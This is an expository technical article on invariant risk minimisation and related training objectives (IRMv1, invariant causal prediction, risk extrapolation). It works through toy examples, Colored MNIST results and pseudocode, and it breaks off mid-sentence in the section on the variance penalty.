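# Invariant risk minimisation and related training objectives: how they work and what they cost to compute

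## Spurious correlations, environments and the idea of an invariant predictor

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a way of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it relies only on patterns that hold in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) as a remedy for models that do well on data like their training data but badly on data from elsewhere. Researchers have since developed a family of related training objectives. Each adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss for some difference between the sources. Whether these penalties improve accuracy is disputed. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, calls the evidence that it beats ordinary training "limited".

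The usual example is an image classifier trained on photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a network can get nearly every training image right from the colour of the ground alone. It then misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach, which any person would easily recognise. Training until no errors remain does not help. As Lopez-Paz describes it, the network learns the colour rule for most images and memorises the few exceptions, so it still fails on the next cow on sand.

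The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial image tagger returned "cow" with 99% confidence for a cow in a pasture, but returned "water", "beach" and "seashore" without "cow" for a cow by the sea. The paper's main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. A classifier trained on ten locations got 19% of animal images wrong at those locations and 41% wrong at nine new ones in the same region with the same species. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes current systems, including Qwen3.5-9B, that still report objects that aren't in a picture when the usual background is present.

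Ground colour is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label changes from place to place. Suppose, as Arjovsky and colleagues do, that 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another. The difference is visible if the photographs from each country are kept separate. If two collections of equal size are merged and shuffled, only the average of 85% remains, and nothing in the data shows that the link between cows and grass varies. Shuffling is nevertheless routine, because most learning algorithms assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. For instance, the NIST handwriting collection came from different writers under different conditions, but MNIST, the digit benchmark derived from it, mixes the writers evenly across the training and test sets. This made the two sets alike but removed the information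 about what stays the same from writer to writer.

### Risk, features and derivatives

An environment is one of several sources or conditions under which someone collects the same kinds of input and label: a country, a hospital, a camera, a year. Many papers say "domain" instead. Write $X^e$ for the input and $Y^e$ for the label in environment $e$. A loss function $\ell$ scores one prediction against the true label. For numbers it is usually squared error; for classes it is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

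$$R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e),Y^e)\big].$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, pools the data from all the training environments and minimises the average loss. The goal is good out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on an environment whose data are distributed differently from the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues express this goal as keeping $R^{\text{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e} R_e(f)$ low, where $e$ runs over every environment that could arise, including those the learner has not seen.

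We can treat a network as two parts: a representation $\Phi$ that turns the raw input into features, and a classifier head $w$, usually a single linear layer, that turns the features into a prediction. The whole predictor is $w\circ\Phi$. People call $w$ a "classifier" even in regression tasks.

Training adjusts a network's parameters, which may number in the billions. The gradient of a risk is the list of its slopes, one per parameter, and each training step moves the parameters a little way downhill. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the risk by recording how each slope changes as each parameter moves. With $d$ parameters, the gradient has $d$ entries and the Hessian has $d^2$, so the Hessian of a large network is too big to write out. A program can still multiply the Hessian by a vector without forming the matrix, which is called a Hessian-vector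 product. Many of the penalties contain gradients, so training on them normally requires second derivatives. A first-order method uses only ordinary gradients.

### A cause, an effect and two noise levels

The example that Arjovsky and colleagues use to motivate IRM has only three variables:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y \leftarrow X_1+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y+\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

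Here $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The task is to predict $Y$ by least squares from $X_1$, from $X_2$ or from both.

| Predict $Y$ from | Best weights, $\sigma^2=10$ | Best weights, $\sigma^2=20$ | Mean squared error in each |
|---|---|---|---|
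| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

In general the best weight on $X_2$ alone is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$, and the best pair is $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. These weights change with $\sigma^2$ because $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The more $Y$ varies, the less that noise matters and the larger the best weight on $X_2$. By contrast, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise unrelated to $X_1$, so the best weight on $X_1$ alone is 1 at any noise level.

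Only the regression on $X_1$ keeps its coefficients, and by training error it is easily the worst of the three. With weights $a$ on $X_1$ and $b$ on $X_2$, the risk comes to

$$R(a,b)=\sigma^2(1-a-b)^2+\sigma^2(1-b)^2+b^2.$$

ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments is equivalent to setting $\sigma^2=15$ and gives $a=1/16$, $b=15/16$. The average training error is 0.94, compared with 15 for the rule $\hat Y=X_1$. At that rule ($a=1$, $b=0$), the gradient is $(0,-20)$ in the first environment and $(0,-40)$ in the second, so a training step in either one would immediately move weight onto $X_2$. The curvature along $b$ is 42 in the first environment and 82 in the second.

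The ERM rule can do much worse than the $X_1$ rule in a new environment. At $\sigma^2=0.01$, the ERM rule has an error of 0.88 and the $X_1$ rule an error of 0.01. Arjovsky and colleagues also count interventions on $X_2$ among the possible environments. If an intervention sets $X_2$ to one million, the squared error of the ERM rule is around 880 billion, while the error of the $X_1$ rule does not change. The $X_1$ rule is the only one with a finite $R^{\text{OOD}}$.

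Minimising the highest risk among the training environments does not fix this. In this example, the noisier environment's risk is at least as high as the other's for any choice of coefficients, so worst-case training returns the regression for $\sigma^2=20$, which puts a coefficient of 0.952 on $X_2$. Subtracting a baseline from each environment's risk does not help either. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution is still a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, and every weighted average of these two risks is minimised by a coefficient of at least 10/11 on $X_2$.

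Matching feature distributions, a common technique in domain adaptation, fails in a different way. It looks for a representation whose features have the same distribution in every environment. But $X_1$, the variable the predictor should use, has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so matching discards it. The variance of any weighted sum of $X_1$ and $X_2$ also differs between the two environments unless both weights are zero, so a perfect linear match would leave no features. The relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ stays constant in this example, and a method has to look for that.

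### Invariant causal prediction

Statisticians already had such a method. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) built it on a property called autonomy, which economists had discussed since the 1940s. A structural equation model is a list of assignments like the three above, each computing one variable from its direct causes and some noise. An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments, and each intervention makes a new environment. If no intervention replaces the assignment for $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same across environments. The distribution of $Y$ given its effects can vary, because an intervention can change how an effect such as $X_2$ depends on $Y$.

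Invariant causal prediction searches for the causes of $Y$ by looking for stability across environments. For every subset of the variables, it tests whether the same regression of $Y$ on that subset, with the same residual distribution, fits all environments. It then reports the variables common to every subset that passes. If each test wrongly rejects with probability at most $\alpha$, the reported variables are all true causes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This is because the true set of causes passes with at least that probability, and when it does, the intersection can contain only variables in that set. The method is cautious, and with only one environment it reports no causes, because the empty subset also passes.

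In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) shows exactly which subsets of measured variables are invariant. If no environment alters the mechanism of $Y$ and the environments differ enough, the invariant subsets are those that contain all the direct causes of $Y$ and none of its direct or indirect effects. The direct causes are therefore the smallest invariant set, but seldom the only one. Adding a variable that is neither a cause nor an effect preserves invariance, since it carries no further information about $Y$ once the causes are known. For the environments to differ enough, they must show that every subset that includes an effect is not invariant, and likewise every subset that omits a direct cause. A collection of environments can meet one of these requirements and fail the other.

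The method is hard to apply to images because the number of subsets grows from about a million for twenty variables to about $10^{236}$ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Peters and colleagues point out that capping the number of causes at $s$ reduces the search to roughly $p^s$ subsets of $p$ variables, but that is still too many when $p$ is the number of pixels. A cleverer search is unlikely to solve the problem. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that deciding whether a non-trivial invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even with two environments and linear models. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of variables.

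No pixel is a cause of the label "cow" in any useful sense. The method also fails even on the small example above. The residuals from regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so with enough data the test rejects $X_1$, along with every other subset.

### The invariant predictor and the IRM problem

Arjovsky and colleagues kept the search for stable relations and changed what it searches over. In place of a subset of given variables they put a learned representation, which training can adjust continuously, so there is no list of subsets to go through. They also dropped the demand that the residuals look alike. Their definition runs as follows. A representation $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor $w\circ\Phi$ across a set of environments if one classifier head $w$ is optimal in all of them at once:

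$$w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for every } e.$$

For squared error and cross-entropy the best unrestricted head is a conditional expectation, which gives the definition a more tangible form. $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h]=\mathbb{E}[Y^{e'}\mid\Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for all pairs of environments and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. Take the cows again, and suppose that the two animals are equally common and that camels favour sand as strongly as cows favour grass. Among pictures with green ground, the share of cows is 80% in the first country and 90% in the second, so ground colour fails. Among pictures with a given animal shape, the share is the same in both.

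Invariance alone is too easy to satisfy. A representation that ignores the input passes whenever the average label is the same everywhere, and it predicts next to nothing. IRM therefore asks for the most accurate predictor among the invariant ones:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

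In the three-variable example, with linear features, the constraint rules out every predictor that uses $X_2$. This leaves the zero predictor, with errors of 20 and 40, and $\hat Y=X_1$, with errors of 10 and 20. IRM selects $\hat Y=X_1$, even though its average training error is sixteen times that of ERM.

The condition concerns only averages. Patel points out that this makes it strictly weaker than invariant causal prediction, which compares whole distributions. (For a yes-or-no label the two requirements coincide given the same features, since the average fixes the distribution.) The weaker requirement lets IRM cope with changing noise in $Y$, but it also makes IRM accept more predictors. Gu and colleagues discuss a case with $Y=X_1+\text{noise}$, where $X_1$ and the noise each have variance one half, and $X_2=sY+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1 and the strength $s$ is ½ in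 one environment and 2 in the other. The best weight for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ is $s/(s^2+1)$, which is 0.4 in both environments, so the effect $X_2$ looks exactly as stable as the cause $X_1$. The mean squared errors are 0.8 and 0.2 for $X_2$ and 0.5 and 0.5 for $X_1$. The totals are equal, so the IRM objective doesn't favour either predictor. Comparing residual variances would have ruled out $X_2$, and so would a third environment with any other value of $s$, which is one reason why the number of environments matters so much.

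The ambiguity disappears when every admissible environment is available. Arjovsky and colleagues admit any intervention that keeps the causal graph acyclic, leaves the mean of $Y$ given its direct causes unchanged, and keeps the variance of $Y$ around that mean within bounds. They state that, across all these environments, a predictor is invariant if and only if it achieves the best possible $R^{\text{OOD}}$, and if and only if it predicts from the direct causes of $Y$ alone.

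That describes the worst case, and the predictor may be used in a milder environment. In a version of the cow problem from Gu and colleagues, 95% of animals stand on their usual ground in one environment and 70% in the other. An invariant predictor ignores ground colour, which helps if the next environment reverses the pattern but may discard useful information if more than half the animals there are still on their usual ground. Missing variables make this loss worse. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, consider an outcome $Y=C_1+C_2+\text{noise}$ where $C_1$ is unmeasured but a proxy $X=C_1-C_2+\text{noise}$ is available. $C_1$, $C_2$ and each noise term have variance 1. Predicting from the measured cause $C_2$ alone gives a mean squared error of 2. Adding the proxy reduces the error to 1.5, and the fitted rule remains more accurate until extra noise of variance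 2 is added to $X$. Someone who expects only mild shifts could reasonably keep the spurious feature.

The constrained problem that defines the invariant predictor is awkward to solve because it has two levels. Checking a single candidate representation $\Phi$ requires finding the best head in each environment, which is a training problem of its own and must be repeated whenever $\Phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fixed the head at the number 1 and replaced the constraint with a penalty on the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to the head. They call this version IRMv1.

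## A gradient penalty that stands in for the two-level problem

Solving the IRM problem directly would require repeating the inner search for the best heads at each of the hundreds or thousands of training steps. Gradient descent on $\Phi$ would also require computing how each environment's best head changes with $\Phi$.

Arjovsky and colleagues removed the inner problems by turning the constraint into a penalty, which they then simplified until only one derivative per environment remained. The general form is

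$$L(\Phi,w)=\sum_e\big[R_e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\,D(w,\Phi,e)\big],$$

where $D$ measures how far the head $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda\ge 0$ is the penalty weight. A usable $D$ has to be zero exactly when $w$ is optimal, and it has to change smoothly so that gradient descent can reduce it.

### Why the distance between classifiers fails

With squared error and a linear head, the best head in each environment has a formula (writing $\Phi$ for the feature vector $\Phi(X^e)$ and $Y$ for $Y^e$):

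$$w_e^*=\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y].$$

Arjovsky and colleagues show that the obvious penalty, the squared distance $\|w-w_e^*\|^2$, fails at the invariant solution it is meant to find. In the three-variable example, $X_1$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X_2$, and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The features are $X_1$ and $cX_2$, where $c$ controls how much of the effect $X_2$ the representation passes to the head, and the head is $(1,0)$. The invariant representation has $c=0$.

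For any other $c$, the best head puts $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the first feature and $\sigma^2/((\sigma^2+1)c)$ on the second. The smaller $c$ is, the larger the second weight becomes, because the regression simply undoes the shrinking. The squared distance is therefore

$$\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\Big)^2\Big(1+\frac{1}{c^2}\Big).$$

At $\sigma^2=10$ this equals 1.7 for $c=1$, 83 for $c=0.1$ and about 8,300 for $c=0.01$. At exactly $c=0$, the second feature is always zero, the head $(1,0)$ is optimal and the distance drops to 0. Gradient descent would never find that point, because near it the distance falls as $c$ moves away from 0, towards heavier use of $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues also tried strongly regularising the regressions, but this did not fix the problem.

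The trouble comes from the matrix inverse. Multiplying it out gives the normal equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]w=\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, which an optimal head satisfies. A penalty can measure how badly $w$ violates them:

$$D_{\text{lin}}(w,\Phi,e)=\big\|\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]w-\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]\big\|^2.$$

In the example, the two sides differ by $0$ in the first coordinate and $c\sigma^2$ in the second, so the penalty is $c^2\sigma^4$. This equals $100c^2$ in one environment and $400c^2$ in the other, and both are smooth functions of $c$ with their minimum at $c=0$. The vector inside the norm is half the gradient of the risk with respect to the head, so the penalty is zero exactly when that gradient is zero.

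### Why one fixed number can serve as the head

Training could still shrink this penalty toward zero without making the predictor any more invariant. For example, dividing all the features by ten and multiplying the head by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the penalty by a factor of 100.

Arjovsky and colleagues closed the loophole by fixing the head in advance. A head can undo any invertible transformation of the features, so any predictor expressed with one non-zero head can also be expressed with another by transforming the features. Only $\Phi$ then needs training, and the goal is to find a representation that makes the fixed head optimal in every environment.

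The head could even be $(1,0,\dots,0)$, which ignores every feature but the first. It seems odd that a representation with a single feature should be enough, and Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it is when everything is linear. Let $v$ be the vector of weights that a linear predictor puts on the raw inputs, so that $v=\Phi^\top w$ for a matrix $\Phi$ and a head $w$, and let each $R_e$ be convex and differentiable. Then $v$ can be split into some $\Phi$ and some $w$ that is optimal in all environments if and only if

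$$v^\top\nabla R_e(v)=0\quad\text{for every } e.$$

If $w$ is optimal on top of $\Phi$, the derivative of the risk with respect to $w$, which is $\Phi\nabla R_e(v)$, is zero. Multiplying by $w^\top$ gives $v^\top\nabla R_e(v)=0$. Conversely, if $v$ is orthogonal to the gradient in every environment, we can choose a matrix $\Phi$ that maps all of these gradients to zero and whose nullspace is orthogonal to $v$. Some head $w$ then satisfies $\Phi^\top w=v$, and the derivative $\Phi\nabla R_e(v)$ is zero in every environment. Since the risk is convex, $w$ is a minimiser in each.

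$v^\top\nabla R_e(v)$ is the derivative of $R_e(w\cdot v)$ with respect to a scalar $w$, taken at $w=1$. So we can test a linear predictor for invariance by multiplying its output by $w$ and checking whether moving $w$ away from 1 would lower the risk in any environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, extend the equivalence to non-linear representations. For squared and logistic loss, linear heads of any dimension admit exactly the same predictors as a scalar head. These include every invariant predictor, but sometimes also predictors that are not invariant, which the penalty then fails to rule out.

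The result is IRMv1:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

$\Phi$ is now the whole predictor, including its output. If there are several outputs, the same scalar multiplies all of them. With $\lambda=0$ the objective is ordinary ERM. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, a 2026 study of text classifiers, still uses this form and describes it as the typical practical relaxation of IRM.

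For squared error, the derivative is $2\,\mathbb{E}[(\Phi(X)-Y)\Phi(X)]$. For cross-entropy with a yes-or-no label coded as 1 or 0, it is $\mathbb{E}[(p-Y)\Phi(X)]$, where $\Phi(X)$ is the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) and $p$ is the predicted probability of "yes". A positive derivative means the predictions in that environment are too extreme, and a negative one means they are not extreme enough. If a feature is more reliable in one environment than in another, the derivative tends to be negative in the first and positive in the second, because no single level of confidence suits both.

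A zero derivative guarantees that the head is optimal only when the risk is convex in the head, as it is for linear heads with squared error or cross-entropy. Arjovsky's thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), points out that with a non-linear head the same penalty could be zero at a meaningless saddle point, and calls the design of penalties for such heads a completely open problem.

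### The penalty in the three-variable example

Let the predictor be $aX_1+bX_2$. With squared error, the derivative that IRMv1 penalises comes to

$$g(a,b)=2\sigma^2\big[(a+b)^2+b^2-a-2b\big]+2b^2.$$

The pooled ERM solution is $a=1/16$, $b=15/16$. At $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, its risks are 0.92 and 0.96, and its derivatives are $+0.59$ and $-0.59$. The derivatives cancel because the pooled solution minimises the average risk. Squaring them before adding prevents this and gives a penalty of 0.34 in each environment. The invariant predictor $(1,0)$ has risks of 10 and 20 and a derivative of zero in both environments. Its objective is 30 for any penalty weight $\lambda$, while the pooled solution's is $1.875+0.687\lambda$. The invariant predictor has the lower objective only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 41.

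The penalty is zero in both environments only if $\sigma^2A+b^2=0$ for both $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$, where $A$ is the square bracket. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $A=0$, so $b=0$. With $b=0$, the equation $A=0$ reduces to $a^2-a=0$, so $a$ is 0 or 1. The only solutions are therefore the null predictor $(0,0)$ and the invariant predictor $(1,0)$, the same two predictors that satisfy the original constraint in this example. With a single environment, the zero-penalty points would form an ellipse. In higher dimensions, Arjovsky and colleagues describe the solutions as the intersection of ellipsoids, one per environment.

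The threshold of 41 compares just two points. The minimum of the objective at that weight lies somewhere else, and it moves towards $(1,0)$ only slowly as $\lambda$ grows:

| $\lambda$ | Weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ at the minimum | Risks at $\sigma^2=10$ and $20$ | Sum of squared derivatives | Error in a new environment, $\sigma^2=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 and 0.94 | 0.92 and 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
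| 41 | 0.61 and 0.58 | 2.5 and 4.7 | 0.087 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 and 0.23 | 6.1 and 12.2 | 0.0024 | 0.061 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 and 0.055 | 9.0 and 17.9 | 0.0000075 | 0.012 |
| Invariant predictor | 1 and 0 | 10 and 20 | 0 | 0.010 |

The reason is that the two ellipses touch at $(1,0)$ instead of crossing. Near that point, a predictor can give the spurious feature a small weight $b$ and adjust $a$ so that the total penalty is only about $0.8b^4$, while its total risk falls by about $60b$. Minimising the total risk plus $\lambda$ times the total penalty then gives $b\approx(18.75/\lambda)^{1/3}$, so cutting the weight on the spurious feature by a factor of ten requires raising $\lambda$ a thousandfold.

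Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, reach a similar result for invariance penalties in general. They expand each training objective in powers of the weight on a shortcut, a method from the physics of phase transitions. In their model, a penalty with a second-order term can reduce that weight to zero at some finite strength. A penalty that starts at fourth order, as IRMv1's does near the shortcut-free point, shrinks the weight steadily but never to zero.

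Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on larger versions of the example, with ten variables in place of each of $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 1,000 samples from each of three environments. Some versions added hidden common causes, and some mixed the inputs so that no single input was a pure cause or a pure effect. IRMv1 recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight set-ups, and in most cases its error was orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. However, these were linear problems that fit the derivation, and one of the three training environments was also used to choose $\lambda$.

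### Estimating the penalty from minibatches

Networks train on minibatches, small random samples of the data, so the derivative in the penalty is only an estimate. Squaring a noisy estimate gives too large a number on average, because the expected value is the true square plus the variance of the estimate. In the three-variable example with batches of 100, the squared derivative of the invariant predictor averages 4 in one environment and 16 in the other, although the true value is 0 in both. For the pooled ERM solution, the averages are about 1.1 and 1.8. A naive penalty that squares the minibatch estimate would therefore be about seven times as large for the invariant predictor, which is the correct answer, as for the ERM solution, because the invariant predictor has much larger residuals.

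Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the bias by drawing two independent minibatches from the same environment and multiplying their derivatives:

$$\widehat{D}_e=g_e^{(1)}\,g_e^{(2)},\qquad g_e^{(i)}=\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ell\big(w\cdot\Phi(X_k^{e,i}),Y_k^{e,i}\big).$$

Here $n$ is the size of each minibatch. The errors in the two factors are independent, so the product is correct on average. A single product can be negative even though the true penalty cannot.

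In practice, one batch split in half does the job. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which looks for directions inside language models that correspond to particular concepts, includes an IRM baseline that divides each environment's examples into even and odd positions and multiplies the two derivatives. It also starts with a penalty weight of 1, raises it later and resets the optimiser at that point. The whole procedure looks like this:

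```
inputs: environments, network phi, warm-up length T, final weight lam

for step = 1, 2, 3, ...
    weight = 1 if step <= T, otherwise lam
    if step == T + 1: reset the optimiser
    risk = 0
    penalty = 0
    for each environment e
        x, y = a freshly shuffled minibatch from e
        w = 1.0                          # stays at 1 throughout
        losses = loss(w * phi(x), y)     # one value per example
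        g1 = derivative of mean(losses at even positions) by w
        g2 = derivative of mean(losses at odd positions) by w
        risk = risk + mean(losses)
        penalty = penalty + g1 * g2
    objective = (risk + weight * penalty) / weight
    update phi by the gradient of objective
```

The scalar `w` never changes; it is there only so that the program can differentiate with respect to it. The last line differentiates `g1` and `g2` again, this time with respect to the network's parameters, which is where IRMv1 needs second derivatives. Dividing by the weight keeps the steps from becoming enormous after the jump. Arjovsky and colleagues' short example program does the equivalent by multiplying the risk by $10^{-5}$ and leaving the penalty unscaled, which amounts to $\lambda=10^5$. The optimiser needs a reset because many optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and the averages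 from the warm-up do not fit the new objective.

The warm-up keeps training away from the null predictor. In the three-variable example with $\lambda=10^5$, the objective has poor local minima beside $(0,0)$, with a total risk of about 60. To reach the neighbourhood of $(1,0)$ from there, training would first have to cross a ridge where the objective is about 190. The pooled ERM solution lies on the other side of this ridge, and the objective slopes down from it towards $(1,0)$. Training that begins with ERM and then raises the penalty therefore ends up near the invariant predictor, while training that begins with tiny weights and the full penalty can get stuck near the null predictor.

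Networks have the same problem. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) proves, for the kind of network it analyses, that a heavy IRMv1 penalty from the first step suppresses the learning of all features, both spurious and invariant, however many environments there are. After enough ERM training, the same penalty strengthens the invariant features and weakens the spurious ones. IRMv1 therefore depends on ERM having already learned the useful features.

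### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues demonstrated the method on images with a task of their own, Colored MNIST, which became the standard first test for methods of this kind. They built each example from an MNIST digit in three steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label of 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the label to predict.
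3. Copy the final label into a colour code, flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment, and colour the digit red for 1 and green for 0.

The colour flips have probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour therefore matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in training, but only 10% in the test. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. The label noise is there to make colour the better predictor in training, so that any method that only minimises training error will rely on colour.

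With perfect knowledge of both digit and colour, the best rule on the pooled data always follows the colour. It would get 85% right in training and 10% in the test. A rule that uses only the shape would get 75% in both. These are the results from 2019, as averages and standard deviations over ten runs:

| Training method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
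| IRM (as IRMv1) | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75 | 75 |

In the test environment, ERM was far less accurate than chance, while IRM was about six points less accurate than a network trained without colour. IRM's test accuracy was also four points below its training accuracy, which suggests that the network still made some use of colour. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 at each value of each network's output. The curves from the three environments lay much closer together for IRM than for ERM, but they separated at extreme outputs, where there were few training examples.

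The penalty works here for the same reason as in the three-variable example. For the ideal pooled rule, the derivative is $+0.058$ in the first environment, where the rule gives colour too much weight, and $-0.058$ in the second, where it gives colour too little. The shape rule has a derivative of zero in both. Its total cross-entropy is higher, at 1.12 against 0.71, so its objective is lower than the pooled rule's only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 62.

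The result has a serious weakness as evidence for IRM. Kamath and colleagues point out that the IRM settings came from a random search that kept the network with the best worst-case accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment, while the ERM settings were arbitrary. When they ran both methods 100 times with random settings and squared error, IRMv1 still had clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they chose the network by its training objective, as someone without test data would have to, it did worse in the test environment than always predicting zero. The result therefore shows that IRMv1 can find a predictor that mostly ignores colour, but not that a user could identify it among the trained networks.

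The task is also fairly easy. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a domain adaptation method matching the distribution of features within each class could in principle solve it equally well, because the mix of digits and the share of each label happen to be the same in every environment.

### When to raise the penalty weight

The results depend heavily on the length of the warm-up. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) reran the original algorithm on Colored MNIST with the jump in $\lambda$ at different steps, and found that it worked only if the jump came at around step 200 to 300. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, made the method work consistently, even without the jump. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent version, raised the penalty weight gradually and did not achieve stable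 training. Its writer later noticed that the original code trains almost as ERM for a while and then jumps straight to the full weight.

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested this for nine methods, most of them with penalties on differences between environments. They tried five penalty weights for each method and chose the weight and stopping point by test accuracy, to give every method its best chance. All nine failed from a random start. IRMv1 reached 54.0% from a random start and 68.9% after a well-chosen period of ERM, compared with 72.1% for a network trained on the shape alone. Too much ERM could also lower accuracy by more than 20 points. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) likewise found that IRMv1's accuracy depended heavily on both the warm-up and $\lambda$, and attributed this to conflict between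 the gradients of the risk and the penalty.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the opposite test. They started six of the methods, including IRMv1, from a network that had learned from shape alone, and trained it on the coloured images with the largest penalty weight they had considered. In every case, test accuracy fell as the network came to rely on colour. They suggest that the penalties may be too weak to keep the network at the right solution, or that wrong solutions may satisfy the penalties too. The three-variable example illustrates the first explanation, since even at $\lambda=10^5$ its minimum still puts some weight on $X_2$.

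## Penalising differences in risk between environments

IRMv1 penalises a derivative, so training with it means differentiating twice. A simpler penalty compares the risks in different environments directly. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) assume in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that future environments will differ from the training environments in the same ways that the training environments differ from each other, but by larger amounts. A predictor whose risk barely changes across the training environments should then have a similar risk when the differences grow. They call this principle risk extrapolation (REx).

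### Environment weights below zero

The minimax form of REx extends group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the highest training risk. That risk is also the highest weighted average of the training risks, if the weights add up to one and none is negative. Mixing the data in the same proportions produces an environment with exactly that average risk, so group DRO prepares for any mixture of the training environments. REx lets the weights go below zero, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$. With $m$ environments, the objective is

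$$\max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}\ \sum_e\lambda_eR_e=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR_e+\lambda_{\min}\sum_eR_e.$$

Colored MNIST illustrates what negative weights can mean. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary mixtures of the training environments have match rates between 80% and 90%, whereas weights of 8 and −7 give $8\times80\%-7\times90\%=10\%$, which reproduces the test environment. The ideal pooled rule, which uses both colour and shape, has a cross-entropy of 0.423 in the first training environment and 0.286 in the second. Applying the same weights to these values gives 1.38, its cross-entropy in the test environment. The shape rule has a cross-entropy of 0.56 in every environment, so minimax REx with $\lambda_{\min}=-7$ ranks it above the pooled rule without using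 any test data. Weights that are too extreme describe impossible environments; for example, 10 and −9 would imply a match rate of −10%.

As $\lambda_{\min}$ falls towards minus infinity, any difference between the risks becomes infinitely costly. Only predictors with equal risk in every training environment remain.

### The variance penalty and its gradient

Krueger and colleagues found a second version, V-REx, simpler, more stable and more effective. It penalises the variance of the risks. Write $\bar R$ for their mean:

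$$L=\bar R+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m),\qquad \mathrm{Var}=\frac1m\sum_e(R_e-\bar R)^2.$$

The original adds the risks instead of averaging them, which makes its $\beta$ equal to $m$ times this one. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* uses the average, as here. The gradient of the variance is

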